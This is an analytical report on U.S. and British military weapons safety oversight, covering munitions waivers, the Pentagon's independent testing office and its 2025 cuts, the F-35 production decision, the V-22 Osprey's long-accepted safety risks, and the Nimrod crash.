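In 1986 the Navy created a formal waiver for munitions that could not meet the new standards. A program could apply for one if the technology did not exist, the cost was prohibitive or the need was urgent. According to *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy*, a NAVSEA group sent the request to a council on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, which added its view of the operational need. The Ship Characteristics and Improvement Board then made the decision.

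A waiver request had to include a technical assessment and the explosives safety board's evaluation "if any", so a weapon could receive a waiver without the board having evaluated it. But the program manager could not grant the waiver alone, and officials had to check every year that the reasons for it still applied. This yearly check put pressure on programs to keep looking for a fix.

Oversight later moved partly outside the Navy. In July 2004 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a Pentagon body that reviews what new weapons must be able to do, required insensitive-munitions certification for all munitions systems, according to *U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions program progress*. Conference material from a defence industry association (NDIA, 2007) describes strategic plans that let the council and the Secretary of Defense's office see how each program executive officer was meeting the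 legal requirements. Some very common ammunition still needed waivers. Patel, describing a joint Army and Marine Corps effort to replace older explosives, reported that artillery shells filled with TNT failed every insensitive-munitions test, and that high-explosive mortar and artillery rounds needed waivers.

### The missing record of overrides

Public cases of the Navy fielding a named weapon against the board's advice, or before its review, are hard to find. Stewart's thesis deals with firefighting and damage control, and published audits contain no clear example either. Programs may usually follow the board's advice, or overrides may leave little public trace because an official who accepts a risk is following normal procedure and has nothing unusual to report. The board's transcripts and minutes would help settle which, but they are internal Navy records.

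Kratovil reports that the number of waivers and exemptions from the Navy's rules on storing and handling explosives fell from 180 in 1995 to 114 in July 1998. A senior commander had to certify the operational need, and ordinary waivers lasted two years. He gives no count of nonconcurrences, or of weapons that went ahead despite one.

Two deployments of Army helicopters and troops on carriers come closest to showing how safety rules are relaxed in practice. In 1994, the Navy did not allow Army crews aboard USS Dwight D. Eisenhower to use hot tube loading, a method of loading rockets. In autumn 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, Army special operations forces aboard USS Kitty Hawk received a waiver to use it. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity reported that another waiver allowed munitions without thermal protection onto the ship. The Pentagon later spent $1 million developing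 shipboard procedures for hot tube loading. These were waivers of shipboard rules, and there is no evidence that the explosives safety board objected to them.

### The Army and Air Force boards

The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board appears to have more formal authority than the Navy's board. It approves munitions for live flight tests and certifies them as safe for operational use, so a program needs the board's approval as well as its review. The board's power to block a program depends on who can overrule a refusal, which the Navy's summary of the other services' boards leaves out.

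The Army divided the work among several bodies. Its Fuze Safety Review Board certified fuze designs, and its approval was included in the documents for the milestone decision. A separate board checked for unresolved hazards before materiel release. By 2014 the Army also had a Weapon System Safety Review Board, which worked with the Navy and Air Force boards to produce the Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014). Joint reviews are particularly useful to the Navy because an Army munition that is acceptable in a depot on land may later be stored in a ship's magazine.

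## The Pentagon's independent weapons testing office

The Pentagon's weapons testing office must send its findings to Congress, whereas the Navy's explosives safety board records its objections in minutes that stay inside the Navy. The testing office's head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, assesses whether major weapons work for ordinary troops under realistic combat conditions. The office, usually called DOT&E, mainly examines performance, but its tests can also expose safety problems, which the director must report to the program manager.

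Congress created the office in 1983, after a Senate vote of 91 to 5, according to a letter from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Lawmakers were reacting to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, in which testers attack a weapon with real munitions to see whether it and its crew would survive. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

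Pentagon resistance continued after the vote. *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes 41 years of efforts to "neuter both the tests and the office itself".

### What the law gives the director

Congress tried to protect the director from the people who buy weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition and can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director can also see any test record in the department and send observers to any operational test.

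A second section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the order of events for a major program. The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing before operational testing can begin. The director also decides how many weapons to buy for the tests. The program pays for the tests, but the contractor's employees generally cannot take part in them. A computer simulation alone does not count as operational testing.

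After the tests, the director writes a report on whether they were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is effective if it can do its job, and suitable if it is reliable and maintainable enough for ordinary units to keep using it. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the congressional defense committees. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it. The Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

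The director has no veto over production. The law requires a report, but it need not be favourable. If the director found that a new missile missed half its targets, the milestone decision authority could still approve full-rate production once the committees had the report, without the director's agreement or a written response to the findings. The office's critical report on the V-22 Osprey in 2000 was likewise only advisory.

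The director can delay production by rejecting a test plan as inadequate. The program cannot start operational tests without an approved plan, and it cannot lawfully reach full-rate production without those tests. But if the Pentagon puts a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, the director only has to report the findings "as soon as practicable" afterwards, so troops may already be using the weapon when the report arrives.

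### The F-35 and the decision that came late

The Pentagon started the F-35 fighter program in 2001 and once expected to begin full-rate production in 2019, according to Defense One (2024). To finish the operational tests, the program needed a simulator that could run the aircraft's own software against modern air defences too complex to reproduce on a test range. Problems in developing the simulator delayed the tests for years. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) reports that the program certified the simulator in September 2023 and ran the remaining 64 test scenarios that month. The testing office's director issued a classified report in February 2024, and Under Secretary William LaPlante approved full-rate production on 12 March.

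Low-rate production is supposed to stay below the full rate until the tests succeed, but GAO found that the factory had been working at or near its full rate for several years before LaPlante signed. Two years before the decision, GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon was going ahead with buying up to 152 aircraft a year, and that each one built before the tests ended could add to later repair costs. By May 2024 the program had delivered more than 990 aircraft to the American services and foreign customers.

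The law had therefore delayed a decision but not most of the aircraft. It had also made the director's report less useful, because nearly a thousand aircraft were already in service or on their way, and any serious flaw would have to be fixed in all of them.

The report contained plenty of bad news. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, based on a redacted copy that the group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, lists several problems:

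- No version of the aircraft was available for missions more than 62 per cent of the time, against a Pentagon target of 70 per cent.
- The aircraft met only one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability.
- The gun could not hit its targets, because of faults in its design and installation.
- Every test flight by the Air Force version used an aircraft that did not meet its stealth requirement.

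The testers also had unresolved concerns about the aircraft's defences against cyberattack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

An aircraft can miss its reliability targets and still be better than the one it replaces, so POGO goes too far in arguing that any one of its most serious findings was reason enough to question whether the F-35 was ready for combat. The redactions also hide the director's overall conclusions, so the public cannot tell whether LaPlante approved production against the office's judgment or with its qualified support.

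POGO found that in October 2024, seven months after the decision, staff for some members of the armed services committees had still not seen any version of the report. The testing office did brief a House subcommittee on the results in March, according to its testimony to the House Armed Services Committee (2024) on 16 April. But the law allows the Pentagon to decide as soon as the committees receive a report, and lawmakers who object can only withhold money. POGO proposed a waiting period between receipt of the report and the decision, and a requirement that the main conclusions be unclassified.

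The government did stop accepting new F-35s at about this time, for a different reason. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the full-rate decision came in the middle of this pause, which lasted nearly a year. The services refused delivery until a package of unfinished new computers and software was stable. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, kept building aircraft and parked them. Six years of combat testing had not held up deliveries, but the services did so by using their right as the buyer to refuse an unfinished product.

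### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave officials seven days to send redundancy notices and end all contractor support. Hegseth immediately placed the office's senior civilian leaders on leave. After 60 days the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

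Accounts of the office's earlier size differ because some count people and others count posts. A defence official told Military Times that it had 94 staff (*Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. By that count, Hegseth eliminated about three-quarters of the posts. The letter from Warren's office puts the budget cut at almost 80 per cent.

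Hegseth justified the cuts by writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a video he added that they would help "warfighters get what they need faster", as DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon later told Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the review. But by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to support the cuts.

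The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* pointed out that Hegseth was saving $300 million while the defence budget grew by billions, and predicted that faulty weapons would cost far more. The Pentagon later proposed a budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste, told Military Times that cutting the testers before such an increase was "suspicious". His main example was Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that he expects to do badly in realistic tests. Defense News puts the official cost estimate at about $175 billion and outside estimates at $1.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion over two decades.

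This evidence of motive is circumstantial. The administration was cutting offices across the government, and no document shows that it wanted to shield a particular weapon. But whatever Hegseth intended, the cuts would make it harder to find out if Golden Dome did not work.

They also showed a weakness in the law, which protects the director's opinions more carefully than the director's staff. The law entitles the director to "sufficient professional staff" but sets no minimum, and the Secretary can decide how many people are enough. At the time, the office had no Senate-confirmed director to dispute the number. In the same memorandum, Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

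Congress has since tried to close the gap by requiring the Secretary, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also told the office to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, with a deadline 60 days after the enactment of a separate spending law. The office had not delivered that report by May 2026, according to Military Times (2026).

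### What the auditors found

Congressional auditors examined the effects from January to June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) compares staffing records from before and after the memorandum. It also draws on interviews with officials in the testing office and the Pentagon's administration, and on documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that provided analysis for the testers and managed the Pentagon's raw test data.

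The office's civilian posts fell from 126 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by September. GAO found that the land warfare group had 19 posts before the cuts, 4 just after them and 5 in January 2026, but the cyber group was back to 9 of its original 10.

The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. GAO reports that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed its oversight. These reasons would justify at least some removals in any year, and GAO did not attribute the whole drop to the staff cuts.

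Even with a shorter list, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Action officers, who each follow a set of weapons, told the auditors that they had taken on extra programs, sometimes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. Ending the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses cut off access to its test data for about two months, and officers working on classified programs had trouble finding secure rooms.

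The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had held a civilian rank roughly equal to that of a two-star general, which helped when they disagreed with the services. Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated those positions, and action officers took on the deputies' duties alongside their own. A more junior official can still write a critical finding, but may have more trouble getting a general to address it before the report is due.

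GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Much of its evidence came from the action officers, who had lost colleagues to the cuts and had an interest in more staff. GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the office had missed because of the cuts. Finding one would be difficult after only a year, and harder if nobody had tested the weapon properly. The staffing figures and the two-month loss of data are better evidence because they do not depend on predictions.

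### Rapid programs outside the office's remit

The law on operational testing applies to major defence acquisition programs. GAO gives the thresholds as more than $525 million for research and development or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The Pentagon has since created faster routes that skip many of the usual steps. The main one is the "middle tier of acquisition", for weapons that the services want to prototype or field quickly.

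In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programs. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

That was a warning about what could happen, and the audit does not show that any service chose the route for this reason. Not every rapid program is important enough to need a Pentagon-level tester, and a small radio upgrade might reasonably go without one. But more programs are taking the rapid route, and a service that chooses it for a new weapon may also be deciding whether the weapon gets an independent test.

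The director can already remedy this in part by designating a program as a major one for testing purposes, which the U.S. Code allows even if the program would not otherwise qualify. Doing so means opposing a military service and then finding people to oversee the program. At her confirmation hearing in July 2025, Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, said she would review requests from Congress to add programs but did not promise to accept them all, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

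GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programs, but made no formal recommendations. Such a requirement would take the choice away from the director, but would achieve little unless the office also had the staff to do the work.

### The case against the office

The case for a smaller office is that independent testing takes time and money, and repeats work the services have already done. Delay also leaves troops fighting with older equipment. In November 2025, Hegseth said he would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk troops face in operations, Military Times reported.

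Each service has its own operational testers, and the Pentagon's office duplicates some of their work by reviewing their plans and results. Congress wanted this overlap because the service testers work for the organisation that is buying the weapon. Parts of the office may still have been redundant, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The Pentagon could make its case much stronger by publishing the internal review and showing which functions it thought unnecessary.

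The cost argument is weaker. The Stimson Center puts the Pentagon's annual spending on hardware programs at $315 billion, so a saving of $300 million is about 0.1 per cent of that. The full cost of testing is higher, because programs pay for their own tests, but good figures have been hard to get. In 2017 Congress ordered the testing office and two other Pentagon bodies to develop a way to collect consistent data on the expected and actual costs of tests.

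The F-35 offers only limited support for the argument about delay. Testing held up the full-rate decision by about five years because a simulator was unfinished, but the factory kept building jets under low-rate orders. By 2024 the program was more than a decade late and $209 billion over its original cost, mostly for reasons unrelated to the testing office. This is only one program, though, and a long wait might do much more harm to a smaller company without low-rate orders.

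There is better evidence that testers arrive too late. A December 2025 GAO audit, cited in the letter from Warren's office, found that Pentagon policies for both major and middle-tier programs largely failed to involve testers early. Problems become harder to fix as a program advances, as happened with the F-35. Lockheed Martin discovered in 2008 that the aircraft's cooling system needed more air from the engine than planned. When the company asked for a new engine design in 2013, officials decided it was too late to change. The resulting wear has helped add $38 billion to the program's estimated lifetime cost.

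Congress helped to create this problem by barring the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. The rule keeps the director from judging a design that the office helped to shape, but it also limits the office's involvement early on, when changes are cheap. Written submissions around Henninger's hearing supported combining the two kinds of testing and involving the office sooner. That could shorten programs without weakening the final report, but it would need more experienced testers at the start, and the office had just lost many of them.

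### The missing public reports

The office cannot block production, so its influence depends heavily on people reading its work. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Access to the collection now requires a Common Access Card, which is issued to military personnel, government employees and some contractors. Henninger, by then the director, ordered the removal herself, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relayed an account by Bloomberg. The director's independence from the Secretary does not protect public access if the director agrees with restricting it.

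A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since many harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. But anyone could have copied the reports during the years they were public. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, available to anyone who knew the addresses, and it posted its own archive. Removing the reports therefore did little to keep old ones from foreign intelligence services, though it could make future ones much harder for the public to find.

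The office had already restricted information in 2021, when it prepared a fuller report for officials and a separate version for the public (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*, 2021). The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no controls on its distribution. POGO argues that another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website, and that citing security in general terms does not override that requirement.

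Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August 2026. They asked him to restore the reports and reverse the staff cuts, and to answer 26 questions about the reorganisation by 26 August. Defense News mentioned no reply when it covered the letter on 31 August, and none appears to have become public since.

### A board with the power to waive requirements

In an AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board can also refer other obstacles upwards for immediate resolution. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in a speech and said the referred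 cases would go to the Deputy Secretary.

Hegseth's memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, along with contracting rules and permissions to connect software to military networks. It tells officials to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also sets a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for an independent test.

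The board cannot waive the director's approval of test plans for a major program, or the report to Congress, because statute requires both. It has much more freedom with AI systems below the major-program thresholds, because many of the rules for those come from the department's own policies. It may also be able to waive some of the Pentagon's rules on who must sign for a known hazard, because those are in a departmental instruction.

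The board has a strong reason to grant waivers because it reports to officials who are accountable for speed. The under secretary who establishes it and the Deputy Secretary, who hears the cases it refers upwards, both receive monthly progress reports on the department's leading AI projects. The strategy does not require a tester or safety engineer to agree to a waiver, and does not require the board to publish its decisions or report them to Congress.

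Congress might still learn about some waivers of testing requirements from the testing office, because the director must assess the year's waivers and any concerns they raise in an annual report. But the director's reduced staff would first have to find out about the waivers, including those for AI systems that are not on the office's oversight list.

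## The V-22 Osprey and risks accepted for years

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward and flies like a turboprop aeroplane. The Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy each fly a version of it and depend on one joint program office inside Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). In November 2000, when the Navy was weeks away from approving full-rate production, the head of the Pentagon's testing office found the Osprey unsuitable for service. In December 2025 congressional auditors found that half of the Osprey's unresolved safety risks were about nine years old or older.

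### A production decision between two crashes

An Osprey crashed in Arizona in April 2000, killing all 19 Marines aboard. It had entered vortex ring state, which happens when a rotor descends fast with little forward speed. The rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Helicopters can enter this state too, but an Osprey has a rotor at each end of its wing, and if only one loses lift, the pilot can suddenly lose control.

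Investigators blamed pilot error, but the program had also done less testing than planned to find out which flight conditions were dangerous. It had meant to test the aircraft's handling under 103 sets of conditions, partly to investigate vortex ring state. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) records that managers cut the list to 49 to save money and make up time, and that pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were at high weight and at speeds between zero and 80 knots. The program also asked for 21 waivers before its final operational tests, including for icing conditions and air combat manoeuvres. GAO pointed out that a program could lose its funding if it failed a test, so managers had good reason to put off difficult tests.

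Philip Coyle, the testing director, reported on 17 November that the Osprey was operationally effective but "not operationally suitable", largely because it was unreliable and took too much work to maintain. Nine days earlier, the Navy's operational testers had found it effective and suitable and recommended it for the whole fleet, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MV-22 ready for Full-Rate Production* (2000).

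Both groups had used the same test data. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 30 November, Brigadier General James Amos, a senior Marine aviation officer, objected that Coyle had treated the problems of a new aircraft as permanent. The tests had begun with a single Osprey and few spare parts, and the program had since made 118 fixes. Ospreys had been ready to fly 57 per cent of the time during the tests, and 73 per cent in the first 13 days of November.

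Amos had a fair point about new machines, although 13 days and nine aircraft are little evidence. He was too optimistic in expecting the heavy maintenance to ease with experience. Between 2020 and 2024, the Marines' Ospreys were ready about 60 per cent of the time and the other two services' about half the time, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025).

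Lee Buchanan, the Navy's acquisition chief, had the final decision and could disregard Coyle. Aviation Week's *Buchanan said to offer MV-22 production approval with caveats* cited Pentagon sources who said he was prepared to approve production with conditions. Reporters expected him to decide on 7 December, but on 5 December the Department of Defense announced that he had asked for more data and would decide later in the month.

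On 11 December another Osprey crashed, this time in North Carolina, killing four Marines. The Marine Corps stopped flying its Ospreys and asked Buchanan to wait until investigators knew the cause, FlightGlobal reported. Defense Secretary William Cohen then began appointing an outside panel. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Regular Briefing* (2000) of 12 December, his spokesman said both the crash and Coyle's report had prompted this.

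But neither Coyle's report nor the 19 deaths in April had been enough to bring in outsiders before the second crash. Four days before that crash, Buchanan held off approving production because he had requested data. Coyle's report may have prompted the request, but this is a guess, because the Pentagon's spokesman did not know what data Buchanan wanted.

The House Armed Services Committee's *V-22 Osprey Program* (2001) records that the panel found no inherent safety flaw in the tiltrotor idea, but told Congress the Osprey was not mature enough for full-rate production or operational use. The panel recommended building as few aircraft as possible while engineers dealt with the problems. At a Senate hearing the same day, Senator Carl Levin asked how the program had come "within a couple of weeks" of approval with such significant safety problems, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's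 *Report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program* (2002).

The testing office found the Osprey suitable in September 2005, and the Pentagon's acquisition executive authorised full-rate production on 28 September, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*. By then the program had spent almost five more years on fixes and tests, but only after a second fatal crash.

### Falsified maintenance records

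A month after that crash, the Secretary of the Navy received an anonymous letter from an Osprey mechanic. According to Time, the letter accused Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman, commander of the Marines' Osprey training squadron at New River, North Carolina, of ordering mechanics to lie on maintenance records until the Pentagon approved full production. Someone had also secretly recorded Leberman telling his squadron that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because "this program is in jeopardy".

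The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed the falsification after 700 interviews, according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey*. Leberman had felt pressure from his superiors, but investigators found no evidence that any of them had told him to lie. They dated the false records to between 20 December 2000 and 11 January 2001, whereas the mechanic had alleged more than two years of deception.

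According to the inspector general's dates, the falsification began after both crashes and Coyle's report, so it did not cause the accidents or mislead the testers. It is still good evidence of the pressure on the program, since a squadron commander risked his career for better readiness figures. The Marine Corps found him and the colonel above him guilty of dereliction of duty, though not in a criminal court, according to the aviation magazine AIN.

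### What the auditors found in 2025

Four Osprey crashes have killed 20 service members since 2022. NAVAIR ordered a review of the aircraft in September 2023, two months before the deadliest crash, and published it on 12 December 2025. GAO released its own audit the same day.

The program office opens a safety risk assessment for each hazard it identifies in the aircraft. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that the office had closed 45 of these assessments but not fully responded to another 34. Six of the 34 covered dangers common to all military aircraft, such as bird strikes, and the program had accepted those dangers for the life of the Osprey. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 had been unresolved for 6 to 14 years.

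NAVAIR also arrived at 28, but it was counting unresolved risks that could have catastrophic results. Among the Navy's aircraft, only the F-35 had more. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that NAVAIR expected 12 of the Osprey's risks to occur at least once per million flight hours, compared with two of the F-35's. Those 12 count as Serious. The other 16 are less likely and count as Medium, which a program manager may accept. The Osprey's catastrophic risks had been open for more than ten years on average, longer than those of any other Navy aircraft.

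Parts failures contributed to seven of the 12 most serious V-22 accidents since 2022, and NAVAIR found that the program office had already recorded the risks behind them.

Accident rates had also risen, as GAO director Moldafsky (2026) told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony on the audit. The rates cover accidents that caused a death, a permanent disability, extensive hospital treatment or at least $600,000 of damage.

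| Service | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2015–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.58 | 13.93 |
| Air Force | 50.58 | 88.74 |

The Air Force's Osprey had the highest accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years GAO examined. The Marine version had one of the ten highest rates among 21 Navy and Marine types in nine years out of ten. The Navy's small fleet had no serious accidents between 2021 and 2024. The Air Force's figures need some caution because the Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents change the rate a lot, and because it uses them for special operations.

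Defenders of the Osprey point out that the Marines' mishap rate is below the fleet average, and Military Times (2025) accepts this. The most likely reason GAO's figures look different is that the defenders count only the worst class of accident, while GAO also included the next class down. Anthony Krockel, a retired Marine colonel who flew the Osprey for eight years, has argued that its record "was not a safety outlier". He also told Military Times that some parts meant to last 10,000 hours were lasting about 2,000.

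Human error is another part of the defence. GAO attributed 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious accidents to mistakes in operating the aircraft and 73 to part failures. Better training and supervision might therefore prevent more accidents than new gears would. But the program office still had a list of dangerous parts it had not fixed.

### The clutch that slips

Each of the Osprey's engines drives a rotor through a clutch in a component called the input quill assembly. If a clutch slips, the aircraft automatically takes all its power from the other engine, through a shaft that links the two rotors. The slipping clutch may then suddenly grip again and send a violent jolt through the drive train. Engineers call this a hard clutch engagement.

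The V-22 program first observed a clutch slipping in 2010 and classified the risk as Serious, which did not require it to ground the aircraft. It redesigned the clutch, ran tests, and updated the simulators and the pilots' procedures. But the clutches kept slipping, and NAVAIR later concluded that engineers had not fully understood how the assembly failed.

Most of these events happened within seconds of take-off, so Marine pilots learned to hover briefly and check for trouble before flying on. This check could not protect a crew later in the flight. On 8 June 2022 an Osprey was making low runs over a gunnery range in California when a hard clutch engagement broke a shaft in the drive system, according to Rosenberg, writing for the defence publisher Janes. All five Marines aboard died, and investigators found no fault with the crew or the maintenance.

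Defense One reported that no Marine had previously died from a hard clutch engagement. For 12 years, crews had survived these events, which probably made it easier for the program to keep accepting a risk classified as Serious.

On 3 February 2023 the services limited how many hours an input quill assembly could fly and grounded some Ospreys until mechanics replaced the part, Seapower reported. NAVAIR's review described these measures as the first effective protection against the worst outcome. A flight-hour limit is a fairly simple precaution, but the services imposed it 13 years after the first event and eight months after the deaths. A redesigned assembly was still in component testing in December 2025, and the military may need until 2034 to deal fully with the problem, according to Newsday.

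Impurities in the steel of the Osprey's gears have caused cracks in 22 cases since 2006, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). One gear broke up in November 2023 and brought down an Air Force Osprey off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. The program office did not formally accept the overall risk until March 2024, the month the fleet returned to flight after a grounding of more than three months.

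According to The Cipher Brief, the crash off Japan happened partly because the pilot kept flying despite several warnings. But accident investigators also found that the program office had not passed on its earlier assessments of the gearbox risk. A crew that knew about the cracked gears might have landed sooner.

### How a signed risk stays unfixed

An accepted risk needs a new signature if accidents show that officials underestimated it, but the acceptance has no expiry date. The Navy's munitions waivers, by contrast, needed a yearly check. NAVAIR enforced its airworthiness standards rigorously when it first certified the Osprey, but it admitted in its review that it did not regularly revisit them to see how the remaining risks had accumulated.

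That matters because officials sign for hazards one at a time and never have to add up the risks. Twelve hazards that each caused one catastrophe per million flight hours would together cause one every 83,000 hours. The three services had 429 Ospreys in June 2025, and if each flew 200 hours a year, the fleet would pass 83,000 hours annually. This calculation is crude because such failures do not always end in disaster. Six of the 12 hazards have produced 74 incidents in flight, three of them catastrophic.

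The risk categories are also so broad that a partial fix can leave a risk in the same category. In December 2024, engineers estimated that a purer steel would reduce the risk of gear failures by 85 per cent, The Air Current reported, yet the remaining risk would still be Serious "for the foreseeable future". The change is well worth making, but it does not affect who must sign to accept the risk.

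Sharing a program office slowed fixes. The three services have different missions, budgets and tolerance for risk, and they had to agree on priorities and find money and spare aircraft for each improvement. When the Air Force's special operations command considered fitting rebuilt clutch assemblies to all its Ospreys, the Marine Corps and the Navy were still deciding whether to do the same, according to Aviation Week's *Gearbox Issue's Root Cause Elusive As USAF Investigates V-22 Crashes*.

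The services also failed to share what they knew. Between 2020 and 2025 they held no joint conference on emergency procedures, and a Marine officer told GAO that he relied on "underground" contacts in other services. Pilots may not hear about a Serious risk even when the users' representative has concurred in accepting it.

The program office's safety process did not cover maintenance and crew experience. Squadrons had raised them as top safety concerns, but the office considered them out of scope because each service manages its own people and training. Problems in these areas could still affect the aircraft. When inspectors checked Osprey logbooks in early 2024, they found more than 40 safety-critical components that had flown beyond their approved lifetimes.

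No outside body had a duty to keep checking whether the program fixed the problems it had found. The testing office's report for the full-rate production decision came out in 2005, five years before the clutch problem appeared. Reviews of the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017 included no way to track whether anyone carried out their recommendations, and NAVAIR found that the program had done very little about them. GAO investigated because a House subcommittee asked it to after the deaths. The program office's risk assessments were not public, and members of Congress complained in 2025 about delays in getting safety data.

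### The response since December 2025

NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy "under established controls" and made 32 recommendations, including fitting the purer gears by 2033, speeding up work on the new clutch assembly and giving the aircraft an overdue mid-life upgrade. Vice Admiral John Dougherty, NAVAIR's commander, also promised "clear risk thresholds". That could be an important change if crossing a threshold forces the services to restrict or ground the fleet, but he did not say it would.

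NAVAIR has told program executive officers to review all their programs' risks every year, and it now requires annual briefings for the people who fly the aircraft. The yearly review makes it harder to forget a risk accepted years ago, although the official conducting it may be the one who accepted the risk. NAVAIR also proposed a readiness and safety steering board that would report to the services' acquisition executives and vice chiefs. The board would bring unresolved risks to more senior people, but they would still be inside the services that fly the Osprey. It had not started work when NAVAIR published its review.

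GAO made five recommendations. It asked the Pentagon to include maintenance and crew risks in the Osprey's safety process, and to decide who is responsible for resolving known risks and for checking progress. The other three concern sharing accident information, holding regular meetings between the services and correcting maintenance records. The Pentagon agreed to all five in December 2025, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026.

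## The Nimrod crash and Britain's military aviation regulator

The Osprey's managers knew about its faulty gears and clutches and accepted the risk. In Britain, a Ministry of Defence team accepted a fire hazard aboard the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft, after a four-year safety study that failed to properly assess the hazard. Eighteen months after the study ended, a fire aboard a Nimrod killed 14 people.

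On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, and had just refuelled in mid-air. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that within 90 seconds the crew received two warnings, one of them for a fire in the bomb bay. They sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode.

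Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot-air pipe at about 400°C. Engineers had created the danger in three stages: they fitted the pipe in about 1969, connected a cooling system to it in about 1979, and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out on 28 October 2009. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, noted that he worked in Ministry of Defence offices, with some ministry staff and without the legal powers of a public inquiry. He still singled out ten people for significant criticism, including two former heads of defence logistics.

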